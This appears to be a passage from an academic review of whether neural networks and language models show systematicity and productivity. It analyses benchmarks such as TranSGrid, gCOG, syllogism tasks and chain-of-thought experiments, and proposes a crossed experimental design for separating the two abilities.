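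Depth also affected the small Transformer's performance. Removing the two-cue study examples lowered its average from 87% to 21%, while removing the one-cue examples lowered it only to 75%. Mondorf and colleagues think going directly from one change to three is harder than going through two first. The two-cue examples may also help by showing how the changes interact.

### TranSGrid: parts that interfere

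In most of these tests, the parts barely interact. For example, "jump" means the same after "walk" as after "run". Qi and colleagues call this elemental composition and think it makes recombination too easy. In TranSGrid, their puzzle of turning one board of digits into another, a move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one. Each move shifts a row or column, swaps neighbouring rows or columns, or rotates a 2 × 2 block, giving 86 possible moves on a 6 × 6 board. Any sequence that reaches the target counts as a solution.

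The test problems contain "induction rules", which are fixed sequences of three to five moves that leave most of the board as it was. There are 12 of them. One rotates two overlapping blocks and then rotates both back:

| After this move | Top row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 4 | 5 6 7 8 |
| Rotate the block in columns 1–2 clockwise | 5 1 3 4 | 6 2 7 8 |
| Rotate the block in columns 2–3 clockwise | 5 2 1 4 | 6 7 3 8 |
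| Rotate columns 1–2 back | 2 7 1 4 | 5 6 3 8 |
| Rotate columns 2–3 back | 2 1 3 4 | 5 7 6 8 |

Four moves have swapped 1 with 2 and 6 with 7, so only four cells differ from the start, whereas a single random move changes about seven on average. People who solve Rubik's cubes use sequences of the same kind.

The seven Transformers had trained on 30 million random sequences of up to nine moves. The ordinary test set also consists of random sequences, but of up to 12 moves. The table gives the results for the largest network, which has 88 million weights.

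| Problems | Solved at first attempt | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid, all | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid, 1 to 4 moves | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| TranSGrid, 5 to 8 moves | 54.3% | 65.2% |
| TranSGrid, 9 to 12 moves | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Variant with separated moves | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Variant with all but the last move supplied | 65.3% | 78.4% |

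The gap between 79.6% and 55.3% understates the difference within the trained lengths. This network solved 97.7% of a separate set of ordinary problems with one to nine moves. If it did equally well on those lengths in the ordinary test set, it solved only about a quarter of that set's problems with 10 to 12 moves. The relevant comparison at five to eight moves is therefore roughly 98% with 54%.

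Accuracy fell as the number of rules rose, and every network solved less than 40% of problems with two rules. Problems with more rules are also longer, averaging 3.1 moves with no rules, 4.8 with one, 7.5 with two and 10.5 with three. Length alone cannot account for the failure at two rules, because only 10.8% of those problems need more than nine moves, and the largest network solves nearly all ordinary problems up to that length. At three rules, three quarters of the problems exceed the trained length, so the effects of length and number of rules are hard to separate.

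The frequency of the parts also changes. Block rotations make up a fifth of the random training moves but 29 of the 47 moves in the 12 rules. By a rough calculation from the sampling procedure, a given rule of three block rotations would occur about 175 times in the training set, and a given rule of five would almost never occur. In Keysers and colleagues' terms, TranSGrid differs from its training data in the distribution of atoms as well as compounds.

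Even so, the largest network seems to have learned the shorter rules. Of the 800 problems with three or four moves, 669 consist of one rule and at most one other move. The network missed about 65 of the 1,600 shortest problems, so it must have solved at least 90% of those 669. It usually failed when a problem contained two rules, although it could nearly always recover one. This looks like a failure to combine rules it had learned, and it is the strongest reason to connect TranSGrid with systematicity.

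### The two variants

Each variant puts back a simplification that Qi and colleagues find in earlier benchmarks. In the first, the moves act on separate parts of the board, so they hardly interfere with each other. The number of problems at each length stays the same, and problems with ten or more moves are unchanged. The largest network then solved 78.4%, almost its score on the ordinary test set, which confirms that TranSGrid's difficulty within the trained range did not come from length.

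In the second variant, the network receives every correct move except the last, which it must supply. This resembles SCAN, where the command already spells out what to do. Qi and colleagues say that performance recovers to roughly the ordinary level, but the largest network does so only with eight attempts. On its first attempt it solved 65.3%, 14 points below the ordinary level.

In the first variant, the moves are on separate parts of the board. Qi and colleagues take this to remove the need for induction, the discovery of rules about how moves interact. The second variant supplies all but one move, which they take to remove the need for abduction, the inference from the two boards to the moves that connect them. The variants don't separate the two demands cleanly. Moves on separate parts of the board leave more visible changes, which makes it easier to work backwards, and supplying all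 but one move also leaves far fewer chances for error. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the demands are closely coupled.

### Whether TranSGrid still measures systematicity

Qi and colleagues conclude that productivity is neither necessary for systematic generalisation nor enough to capture it. That it isn't necessary follows from the definitions, as the bounded combiner illustrates. Showing this in a real network would require one that recombines well within the trained lengths and fails beyond them. On TranSGrid, the networks do badly in both ranges. Results on the ordinary test set come closer to this pattern, with nearly perfect scores up to nine moves and poor ones after that. But its problems are random sequences like those in training, so success on them is only weak evidence of systematicity.

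The second half has better support, since the variant with separated moves is far easier than TranSGrid at the same lengths.

It is less certain that models find TranSGrid hard because they lack systematicity. Someone can understand every turn of a Rubik's cube, and predict the result of any series of turns, without being able to solve the cube. She can work out the result of a new combination when she is given one, but she cannot find the combination that leads to a chosen result. Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples all require only the first ability, since a listener who understands "Mary loves John" does not have to discover the sentence. TranSGrid requires both abilities, and its scores do not show which one a model lacks.

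Its measure of abductive difficulty also depends partly on length. Qi and colleagues convert the number of changed cells into the number of random moves that would typically change as many, and subtract this from the actual number of moves. In the example with the two blocks, four changed cells correspond to 0.6 of a move, and subtracting this from the four actual moves leaves 3.4. A formula converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.22, and the scores are grouped into five levels. Because the difference can't exceed the number of moves, a problem needs at least nine moves to reach the highest level. From the lowest level to the next, accuracy drops even though the share of problems beyond the trained length falls slightly, from 6.2% to 5.7%. So the measure captures something besides length, but a researcher who used the full scale would also be varying length.

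A forward version of the puzzle would be a better test of systematicity. The network would receive a board and a list of moves and have to produce the resulting board, after training in which certain moves never appeared next to each other. The moves would still interfere, which is what is new in TranSGrid, but the network would not have to search for the combination. The variant that supplies all but the last move partly tests this, because the network has to follow the given moves before it can find the missing one. The largest network scored 65.3% on that variant, which suggests that following interacting moves is also hard for it, though the score still depends on finding the last move.

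## Whether the two abilities come apart in reasoning tasks

Three studies of reasoning each tested the same networks for both systematicity and productivity, and their results differ on which is harder. In arithmetic with variables, networks did worst on new combinations. On questions about a grid of coloured letters, they could handle new combinations but failed completely at greater depth. In syllogisms, they did about as well on unseen long arguments as on familiar ones, but worse on unseen short ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between training and test problems that the terms "systematicity" and "productivity" don't capture.

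### Arithmetic with variables

In *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of the pretrained model T5, from 250 million to 3 billion weights, on problems such as "A=1, B=2, C=A+2, C=?". They arranged ten kinds of problem in a "skill tree", in which harder kinds combine or extend easier ones, then trained the models on some kinds and tested them on another. Accuracy on the training kinds always reached at least 99.5%, so a poor test score doesn't mean a model had failed to learn the parts.

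The ranges in the table cover the three sizes. The last column shows the network's average accuracy as it trains further on the test problems, with most of the weight on the earliest stage.

| Label | Main training problems | Test problem | Accuracy at first | During further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | A=1, B=2, B=? and A=1+2, A=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, B=? | 35–52% | 82–97% |
| Systematicity | A=1+2, A=? and A=1, B=2, C=3, C=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, C=3+4, C=? | 32–36% | 75–95% |
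| Systematicity | The same two, and A=1, B=A, B=? | A=1, B=2, C=B+3, C=? | 51–58% | 80–94% |
| Systematicity | The same three | A=1+2, B=2+3, C=B, C=? | 39–41% | 77–95% |
| Systematicity | A=1, B=2, B=?, A=1+2, A=? and A=1, B=A, B=? | A=1+2, B=A+3, B=? | 23–28% | 28–33% |
| Systematicity | A=1, B=2, C=B+3, C=? and A=1+2, B=2+3, C=B, C=? | A=1+2, B=A+3, C=B+4, C=? | 22–25% | 21–28% |
| Productivity | A=1, B=2, B=? | A=1, B=2, C=3, C=? | 100% | 100% |
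| Productivity | A=1+2, B=2+3, B=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, C=3+4, C=? | 100% | 100% |
| Productivity | A=1+2, B=A+3, B=? | A=1+2, B=A+3, C=B+4, C=? | 57–62% | 59–64% |

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the networks struggled most with systematicity. But two of their three length tests don't measure productivity, because they add formulas without requiring longer reasoning. The answer to "A=1, B=2, C=3, C=?" takes a single look-up, as does the answer to "A=1, B=2, B=?". With three separate sums instead of two, the network still has to work out only one of them. T5's perfect scores on these tests show that it can ignore one more irrelevant formula. Not every model can, since the smaller version of BART, another pretrained model, scored only 60% once there was a third sum to ignore.

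Only the test with chained sums lengthens the reasoning, from two sums in a row to three, and there T5 scored 57% to 62%. But this test also gives a variable a new role. B both takes its value from another variable and passes its own value on, which no variable does in the training problems. A term gains the same kind of new role when an argument grows from one premise, "all a are b", to two. Training on three chained sums and testing on five would have been a cleaner test of length, because further sums would not add another such role.

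The recombination tests have the opposite flaw, because five of the six contain more sums than any of their training problems. The exception, "A=1, B=2, C=B+3, C=?", stays within the number of formulas, sums and look-ups seen in training, and it has the best score of the six.

Still, the study allows a comparison that most benchmarks do not, because two of its test problems appear under both labels. On three separate sums, networks trained on two separate sums scored 100%, while networks trained on lone sums and plain look-ups scored 32% to 36%. On three chained sums, the corresponding scores were 57% to 62% and 22% to 25%. Both groups faced the same test problems, so difficulty can't explain the gaps. This is good evidence that the lower-scoring networks lacked something that practice with the right combination supplies.

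On the separate sums, the networks may have lacked only a small part of what the task required. They had practised choosing among plain numbers and calculating a lone sum, but not choosing among sums. A network that calculated one of the sums at random would score 50% with two sums and 33% with three, roughly what T5 scored. Kudo and colleagues suspect that the networks had trouble accessing arithmetic facts. When they replaced the sums with operations on strings, such as joining 12 and 34 into 1234, the largest network's accuracy with three formulas rose from 36% to 87%.

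Once networks train on the test problems themselves, they quickly do well where the answer takes one calculation but continue to do badly where one sum feeds into another, whichever label the test has. Across the nine settings, accuracy tended to fall as the test required more look-ups than training (an average rank correlation of −0.61) but hardly varied with the number of added variables (−0.07). Nine settings are few, but the pattern suggests that the networks mainly struggled to keep a result and reuse it. Qi and colleagues also found that accuracy in the TranSGrid puzzle dropped when rules interacted, even at familiar lengths.

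Writing out the intermediate steps did not help with either ability. Kudo and colleagues trained T5 to write each calculation before the answer, and counted a response as correct only if every step matched. Before further training, T5 had zero accuracy on all five tests in which one variable takes its value from another, including the length test with chained sums.

### Questions about coloured letters

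*On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning* (Ito, Dan and colleagues, 2024) reports that depth was the greater obstacle. In its task, gCOG, a network receives a 10 × 10 grid containing coloured letters and an instruction such as "Does the red *a* exist?" or "Get the location of the red *b*". The task uses eight operations, 26 letters and ten colours. An "if… then… else" clause can join instructions into a tree. A single instruction has depth 1, a tree with one conditional has depth 3, and trees with nested conditionals have depths 5 and 7.

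Ito and colleagues trained six types of network from scratch, two recurrent and four based on Transformers. Two of the Transformer-based types use cross-attention, which lets the network use one stream of information, such as the instruction, to select what is relevant in another, such as the grid.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New pairings of operation and object, depth 1 | All networks above 78%, the two with cross-attention above 97% (chance is 33%) |
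| New combinations of operations in a tree, depth 3 | Best network 65.7%, next best 54.1% |
| Deeper trees, after training on depths 1 and 3 | All networks at or below chance at depths 5 and 7 |

The best network at depth 3 was modelled on the Perceiver, a design for combining several kinds of input. It scored 75.4% on familiar combinations with new grids, about ten points higher than on unfamiliar combinations. Adding layers to a standard Transformer, up to four, improved its scores on recombination but not on deeper trees. Relative position marking did not improve scores on deeper trees either.

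Ito and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They suggest that systematicity requires a network to exchange parts within a structure it already knows, while productivity requires it to build a new structure, which takes a further level of abstraction. They know of no mechanism in modern Transformers that would make this possible. Their distinction fits their results well, but their claim about Transformers is too general, because Griffiths and colleagues cite networks as proof that fairly robust length generalisation is possible in some settings. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) adds that Transformers can handle longer inputs on one task after training on related tasks, even when training on the first task alone is not enough. So an architecture that fails on longer problems after one kind of training may succeed after another.

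The networks may also have failed for a simpler reason, which is that no training tree has more than one conditional, so they never saw one conditional inside another. Depth 5 introduces nesting, just as three chained sums introduce a variable that both receives and supplies a value. Training on depths 1, 3 and 5 and testing on 7 would show whether networks can extend a nesting pattern they have already seen. Computation may also matter, because the Transformer in the main comparison had only one layer to process the conditionals. The networks can't have failed by ending their answers too early, since every answer in gCOG is a single label.

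### Syllogisms with unseen long and short chains

*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2025, revised 2026) uses seven types of syllogism, which can have more than two premises. The simplest type is a single chain, such as "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d". The other six combine one or more chains with a premise of the form "no a are b", "some a are b" or "some a are not b".

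In the first task, premise selection, a network receives a knowledge base of roughly 40 statements about invented words and a conclusion that follows from some of them. It must list exactly the premises that the conclusion needs. In the second task, proof by contradiction, it must name a statement that would follow if the conclusion were false but that the knowledge base refutes.

Vargas Guzmán and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a small version of T5 on these tasks. One split holds out the five shortest chain lengths of each type for testing, and the other holds out the five longest. "Seen" in the table refers to models trained on all lengths. None of the models was trained on the knowledge bases used in the test.

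| Task and model | Short chains, seen | Short chains, unseen | Long chains, seen | Long chains, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise selection, GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Premise selection, T5 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Contradiction, GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Contradiction, T5 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

One study calls success on unseen long chains "recursiveness" and success on unseen short chains "compositionality", and concludes that language models have a reasonable amount of the first but lack the second. "Compositionality" here means recovering a shorter inference from longer ones, so a model that can connect a to d through b and c should also be able to connect a to c through b. Both splits vary only length, and neither withholds a combination of known parts at a fixed length. The result therefore doesn't show a dissociation between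 productivity and systematicity.

The result is interesting as a matter of inferential coherence, the nearest idea in Fodor and Pylyshyn, since it would be odd for a reasoner to master arguments with six premises and fail on arguments with two. But it isn't evidence about whether a reasoner can have systematicity without productivity, or the reverse.

The contrast between short and long chains also depends on the baselines. On premise selection, GPT-4o-mini scored only six points lower on unseen short chains than on unseen long ones, and T5 scored four points higher. On the second task, GPT-4o-mini's two scores were almost equal. The drops from baseline differ mainly because models trained on all lengths were nearly perfect on short chains and much weaker on long ones. Long chains are rare in the data, so removing them from training may have made little difference.

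*Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) avoids this imbalance by using 1,000 training examples for every combination of type and length in the same premise-selection task. It compares Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models trained in the ordinary way with those trained by meta-learning, where each problem comes with three solved examples of the same type. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 7 billion weights. For the unseen lengths in the second row, the solved examples came from the trained lengths.

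| Training | Short, seen | Short, unseen | Long, seen | Long, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 71% | 94% | 81% |
| Meta-learning | 98% | 76% | 98% | 90% |

With balanced data, the models lose accuracy on both shorter and longer chains. The loss is still larger on shorter chains, so Vargas Guzmán and colleagues were right about the asymmetry, but the near-perfect transfer to longer chains disappears. The two studies also used different models and training, so balancing the data may not fully explain the difference in results.

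Scoring also accounts for part of the asymmetry. An answer counts as correct only if it contains no unnecessary premises, even though a proof with extra premises is still valid. Accepting such answers raises GPT-4o-mini's score on unseen short chains by 9 points, to 0.85, and by 26 points at the shortest length. T5 gains only 2 points on unseen short chains, and neither model gains more than 2 points on unseen long chains. The stricter rule is reasonable because a model that adds about five unnecessary premises, as GPT-4o-mini did on average in these cases, has not identified what the conclusion depends on. But adding unnecessary premises is a milder failure than being unable to find a proof.

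Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the errors of their largest model. On unseen short chains, 28% to 43% of the wrong answers contained the right premises plus unnecessary ones. On unseen long chains, 82% to 90% of the wrong answers left out necessary premises. They infer that the models are biased towards the lengths they trained on. This one bias could cause some of the errors on both short and long chains.

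The averages also hide large differences between types of syllogism. The table gives premise-selection scores on short chains for three of the seven types.

| Type | GPT-4o-mini, seen → unseen | T5, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| A single chain proves "all a are b" | 1.00 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| Two chains and "some a are not d" prove "some b are not c" | 0.91 → 0.20 | 0.96 → 0.35 |
| Three chains, a "some" premise and a "no" premise prove "some b are not c" | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.71 → 0.49 |

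Vargas Guzmán and colleagues use the single chain as their example to define compositionality, and T5 recovers short chains almost perfectly. Models score worst on a type that they confuse with another type whose conclusion has the same form. They try to build the wrong kind of argument and invent premises to complete it. The difficulty also depends on the task. When the models had to find a contradiction for the same type, GPT-4o-mini's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.90, while T5's fell from 0.98 to 0.23. The general claim that language models lack compositionality, even in this study's sense, is therefore too strong.

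### What a double dissociation would show

T5 did better on length tests than on recombination tests, and Ito and colleagues' networks did the reverse. Researchers who study brain injury call a similar pattern a double dissociation, in which one patient performs normally on one task and badly on a second, while another patient shows the opposite. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives the example of two patients, HM and KF. HM could repeat a short list of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF could form new long-term memories but could recall only the first of two digits. Together, these cases were evidence against the theory that new memories must pass through the short-term store that holds the digits.

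A patient who can do one task but not another may fail only because the other is harder. For example, someone who can read common words but not rare ones need not have separate systems for the two, since rare words are harder to read. Researchers therefore value a second patient with the reverse pattern, which is less easily explained by difficulty alone.

The inference assumes that the two patients face the same two tasks, that their minds had the same basic organisation before the injury, and that the injury removed parts without adding new ones. None of these assumptions holds across the three studies. The tasks are different, T5 and the Perceiver-like network did not start with the same basic organisation, and training builds abilities instead of removing them. Together, the studies support only the conclusion that tests labelled "productivity" are not always harder than tests labelled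 "systematicity".

Two networks can each do better on a different test even if they differ only in general quality. For example, network A might score 90% on a recombination test and 70% on a length test, while network B scores 30% and 50%. A does better on recombination than on length, and B does the reverse, but A beats B on both tests. A difference in general quality could explain this if recombination scores hold up at first and then collapse as quality declines, while length scores fall steadily. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, therefore looks for pairs of patients in which each beats the other on one test. Here, that would mean A beats B on recombination and B beats A on length. If A scored 90% and 50%, and B 60% and 80%, no single scale of quality could account for the results.

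None of the three studies convincingly shows models ranking differently on productivity and systematicity. In gCOG, no network rose above chance on deeper trees, so the results could not show a reversal in ranking. For syllogisms, T5 beat GPT-4o-mini on unseen short chains, 0.84 to 0.76, and lost on unseen long ones, 0.80 to 0.82. But the difference on long chains is tiny given how widely scores vary between knowledge bases, and both tests concern length, so they don't compare the two abilities.

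CTL++ is more promising. The recurrent network did far better on it than the Neural Data Router, but the router is perfect on longer chains. If the recurrent network did clearly worse on those chains, the two would form a proper crossing, with each model better on one test.

A double dissociation between productivity and systematicity would still not show that they have separate sources. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. It would be wrong to conclude that people digest the two foods with different systems. Two tasks can use almost all the same parts of a system and still dissociate if each depends on one small part that the other does not need, or needs less. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* makes a similar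 argument using a simple electrical system, where damaging the parts one after another can produce double dissociations that typically do not reveal how the system divides into modules.

A network could show a double dissociation between productivity and systematicity and still fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's single explanation of both. Suppose that it uses the same constituents and rules for every problem, but has one component that determines when it stops and another that sorts new words into categories. Damage to the first component would mainly lower its length scores, and damage to the second would mainly lower its recombination scores.

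A stronger pattern is reversed association, in which scores on two tasks move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. Kadlec and van Rooij accept an earlier demonstration that this is enough to infer at least two underlying processes. Those processes may still share most of their parts. Davies's own answer to such worries is that double dissociations were meant as evidence that can make one explanation more likely than its rivals, not as proofs. For neural networks, the rivals include differences in training data and position marking, which researchers can test directly by changing one at a time.

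### Crossing combination with length

A more informative experiment would test one network on one task, using four sets of problems: short problems with only familiar combinations, short problems with one unseen combination, long problems with only familiar combinations, and long problems with one unseen combination.

| | Familiar combinations | One unseen combination |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems | 0.98 | 0.80 |
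| Long problems | 0.70 | ? |

The network keeps about 82% of its original accuracy (0.80/0.98) on unseen combinations and about 71% (0.70/0.98) at greater length. If the two effects are independent, these fractions multiply, and the missing score, for unseen combinations at greater length, should be 0.98 × 0.82 × 0.71 ≈ 0.57.

A score of 0.57 would fit two separate difficulties, though it would not show what they are. A score well below this, such as 0.35, would mean that new combinations are harder in long problems than in short ones. A score near 0.70 would mean that new combinations mostly affect problems that are already too hard because of their length. This might happen if one weakness, such as trouble with certain symbols, caused both losses.

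If the losses added up instead of multiplying, the prediction would be 0.98 − 0.18 − 0.28 = 0.52 rather than 0.57. With independent sampling, each part of the test would need about 700 problems to separate the two predictions by two standard errors.

The number of unseen combinations also has to stay the same. If a long problem contained three of them and each had the usual effect, the prediction would fall from 0.57 to 0.38, and length would appear to make recombination harder.

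Arithmetic with variables would suit such an experiment. Besides addition and subtraction, Kudo and colleagues' problems use "max" and "min", which return the larger or smaller of two numbers. A researcher could train a network on chains of two to four operations in which "max" never receives the result of a subtraction, then test it on chains of four and eight operations in which this happens either once or not at all. Every network would already have been trained on variables that both receive and supply values. Repeating the experiment with better position marking would show whether the change improves performance on long problems, on unseen combinations or on both.

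Ito and colleagues' results come fairly close to this design within the trained depths. New combinations could have lowered the Perceiver-like network's accuracy by at most three points at depth 1, where it scored above 97%, but they lowered it by about ten points at depth 3. This suggests that recombination gets harder with depth, but the evidence is weak because the networks at the two depths were trained differently and the new combinations were of different kinds.

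*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) reports results for every cell of a similar table for language models. Each problem is a short story about points on a grid, in which every sentence gives the direction from one point to another. The model must work out the direction between two points that the story connects through one or more steps. For what they call a systematicity test, the researchers replaced the English direction words with invented ones and included example stories in both vocabularies in the prompt. The table shows the results for o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The last column, which is not in the study, multiplies each English score by the fraction of its one-step accuracy that the model kept with invented words.

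| Steps | English words | Invented words | Prediction if losses multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.51 | – |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The predictions are very accurate. Invented words roughly halved o4-mini's accuracy at every length, which suggests that it either worked out the vocabulary for a given problem or didn't. If it had misread each invented word independently, the errors would have built up with every sentence, and it would have been close to guessing at ten steps. The older GPT-4o can't be used for this check because its accuracy with invented words fell from 0.37 at one step to 0.14 at two, and random guessing among the eight directions would score about 0.13.

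Independent losses here do not show that systematicity and productivity are independent. An invented word is a new part, and learning its meaning is different from recombining known parts. Ten steps was not a new length, because the prompt included an example with ten. To test recombination properly, McPheat and colleagues would have had to withhold certain pairs of ordinary directions, such as "left" followed by "above", from everything the model had read.

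## Whether the distinction can be applied to large language models

Researchers cannot withhold "left" followed by "above" from a model already trained on much of the internet. A researcher who trains a small network on SCAN knows every command in the training set, so she can tell which test commands are longer and which contain a new pair. She rarely has the training text for a large language model, and even public training text is too large to check thoroughly. A search for one phrase would miss translations, paraphrases and computer programs with the same structure.

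Whether a problem is "longer than any in training" also depends on the unit of length. A model may have read whole novels but few arguments with more than ten dependent steps, so a twenty-step problem could be short for it in words but long in steps. Whether elements were "never combined" in training depends on how similar two combinations must be to count as the same, and no rule determines this. A model may never have read that a teapot is north of a violin, but it has read many sentences of the same form.

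Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, use the term "combination leakage" for cases where a model saw the test combinations during pretraining. Leakage casts more doubt on successes than on failures, because earlier exposure could explain why a model solved a supposedly new problem but not why it failed one.

### Invented words, fine-tuning and written rules

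Invented words are the simplest remedy, because the training text can't contain a pair of words that a researcher has just made up. But the model has to learn the words before it can combine them, and in the tests of directions on a grid this seemed to reduce o4-mini's accuracy by about half. Once the prompt defines an invented word as "left", the model can also translate it back and use a combination it already knows. Invented words don't make a problem longer, so they don't help with productivity.

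A researcher can fine-tune a model on data she controls. She then knows which lengths and combinations the fine-tuning left out, but not what the model had already learned. Training a model from scratch on a known text removes this uncertainty. Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that experiments with carefully controlled learning conditions can help test theories of how people acquire language. But a model trained from scratch on little text may behave quite differently from a large one.

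Xu and colleagues avoid the split. In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls four cells and has two possible values, so there are 16 strings. The model sees all 16 with their grids and writes a program that reproduces them. The researchers then convert the program into a table of rules and add up the number of letters and cells in each rule.

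- A program that has found the structure needs eight rules, one for each value of each letter. Each rule links one letter to four cells, so the table has size 8 × (1 + 4) = 40.
- A program that just lists the examples needs 16 rules, each linking four letters to 16 cells, so the table has size 16 × (4 + 16) = 320.
- Every grid that the program gets wrong adds 20.

The score for a table of size *L* is 100 × (320 − *L*)/280, limited to the range 0 to 100. In the language of family relations, a score of 100 corresponds to the bounded combiner and 0 to the enlarged phrase book. An ordinary accuracy test could not distinguish the two.

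| Model | Each letter controls a row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 16 examples are enough to work out the rules in every version. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, did best when each letter controlled a row, which appears as one unbroken stretch of text. So the method does not entirely remove the influence of training, since models may find the rules more easily when the layout is familiar.

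The method also requires more than systematicity. When Xu and colleagues showed the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 only eight examples from the block version and asked for the other grids, it got 87% right, but its programs for the same version scored 1.9. The model always wrote a correct program when the prompt stated the rules, so lack of programming skill does not explain this gap. But failing to state a rule is weak evidence that a model lacks it, because native speakers recombine words without being able to write a grammar. The method does not test productivity either, because every string has four letters.

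### Training on short chains of thought

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, to run both a length test and a recombination test. Each problem consists of a string of Greek letters and a list of operations to apply in order. "Reverse" turns the string around, "rotate" moves the first letter to the end, "substitute" swaps letters in fixed pairs, "duplicate" writes every letter twice, and "deduplicate" removes immediate repetitions.

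For the length test, they trained some versions of the model to write out each step and others to give only the final string. All the training sets contained about 5,000 steps in total. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Length of training chains | Steps written: 3-step test | Steps written: 9-step test | Answer only: 3-step test | Answer only: 9-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
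| 1 | 91.8% | 22.3% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 | 100% | 90.4% | 51.0% | 5.7% |

Written steps greatly improved accuracy on nine-step chains but did not remove the effect of length. A model that completes 99.3% of three-step chains should complete about 98% of nine-step chains if its accuracy per step stays the same, but the actual figure was 79.3%.

For the recombination test, the researchers excluded one operation from every multi-step training example. That operation appeared in training only by itself, much as "jump" does in SCAN. The other four operations appeared in chains of three and five steps.

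| Operation practised only by itself | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.5% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 87.1% |
| Rotate | 96.5% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 80.1% |
| Deduplicate | 97.9% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 76.7% |
| Substitute | 96.8% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 70.7% |
| Duplicate | 93.6% | 84.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% |

The nine-step chains test productivity and systematicity together, since all are longer than any chain in training and most contain an operation that the model has never used in a chain. Accuracy averaged 76%, compared with 97% at three steps. Models that gave only the answer did very badly here too, scoring 9.7% when the missing operation was "rotate" and 1.5% when it was "deduplicate".

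These figures don't show whether the two demands make each other harder. A crossed design would need a model trained on the same mixture with no operation left out, and the study has no such model. The nearest comparison is the model trained on chains of three and five steps, which scored 100% and 90.4%. The number of new combinations also grows with chain length. If the test chains draw evenly on the five operations, about half of the three-step chains don't contain the missing operation, whereas nine-step chains contain it 1.8 times on average.

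A rough calculation can allow for this. If each use of the missing operation lowers accuracy by the same proportion, the 97% at three steps becomes 0.97³, or about 91%, at nine. Multiplying by the 90.4% for length gives about 82%, against an observed 76%. The different training data could easily account for a gap of that size, so there is little sign that combining the two demands lowers accuracy any further.

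Models performed worst when "duplicate" was the operation left out of the multi-step training examples, perhaps because it doubles the string. Without it, no string in those examples grows along the way, so the model gets less experience with long strings as well as with the operation itself.

### Written steps as memory

Written steps seem to supply the expandable memory that Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lack. Like a Turing machine's tape, the text can grow with the problem while the model's weights stay the same.

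The models of Liang, Yuan and Zhou use their text in this way. Each written step normally records the current string and the operations still to come. When the researchers removed this record from the training format, average accuracy fell only from 97% to 96% on three-step chains but from 85% to 68% on seven-step chains. This is the pattern to expect if the record serves as a memory aid, because longer chains require the model to keep track of more.

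A chain of thought is still a limited kind of tape. A language model can take in only so much text at once, although Fodor and Pylyshyn would presumably excuse this as they excuse a thinker who runs out of paper. Reading less reliably as the text grows is harder to excuse, because a Turing machine reads every square of its tape equally well. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) say in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that models get worse with longer inputs even when they can solve each part of the task separately. If so, more text gives a model more memory but also makes that memory harder to use.

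Success with a chain of thought doesn't refute the 1988 argument either. The written steps consist of symbols that recur and combine, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could describe a language model, together with the text it writes, as a network that implements a symbol system.

Written steps turn a long problem into a series of short ones only if each step looks familiar to the model. Liang, Yuan and Zhou prove a bound on the error of a whole chain of *T* steps:

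error on the whole problem ≤ *C* × *k* × (sum of the errors on the *T* steps)

Here *k* is the number of tokens written per step, and *C* is a constant independent of *T*. With *n* training examples for each step, the part of the bound due to limited data grows only as √(*T*/*n*), because the model uses the same weights at every step. With *n* fixed, quadrupling the number of steps therefore doubles this part.

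But the theorem assumes that the training examples for each step come from the situations that arise in the long problem. If they don't, each mismatch adds another term. In the experiment, a model trained on chains of three had no training examples that listed more than three remaining operations. In a nine-step problem, the list is longer than that for the first six steps, and only the last three steps form a short problem like those in training. This may be why accuracy fell faster than accumulated errors would predict.

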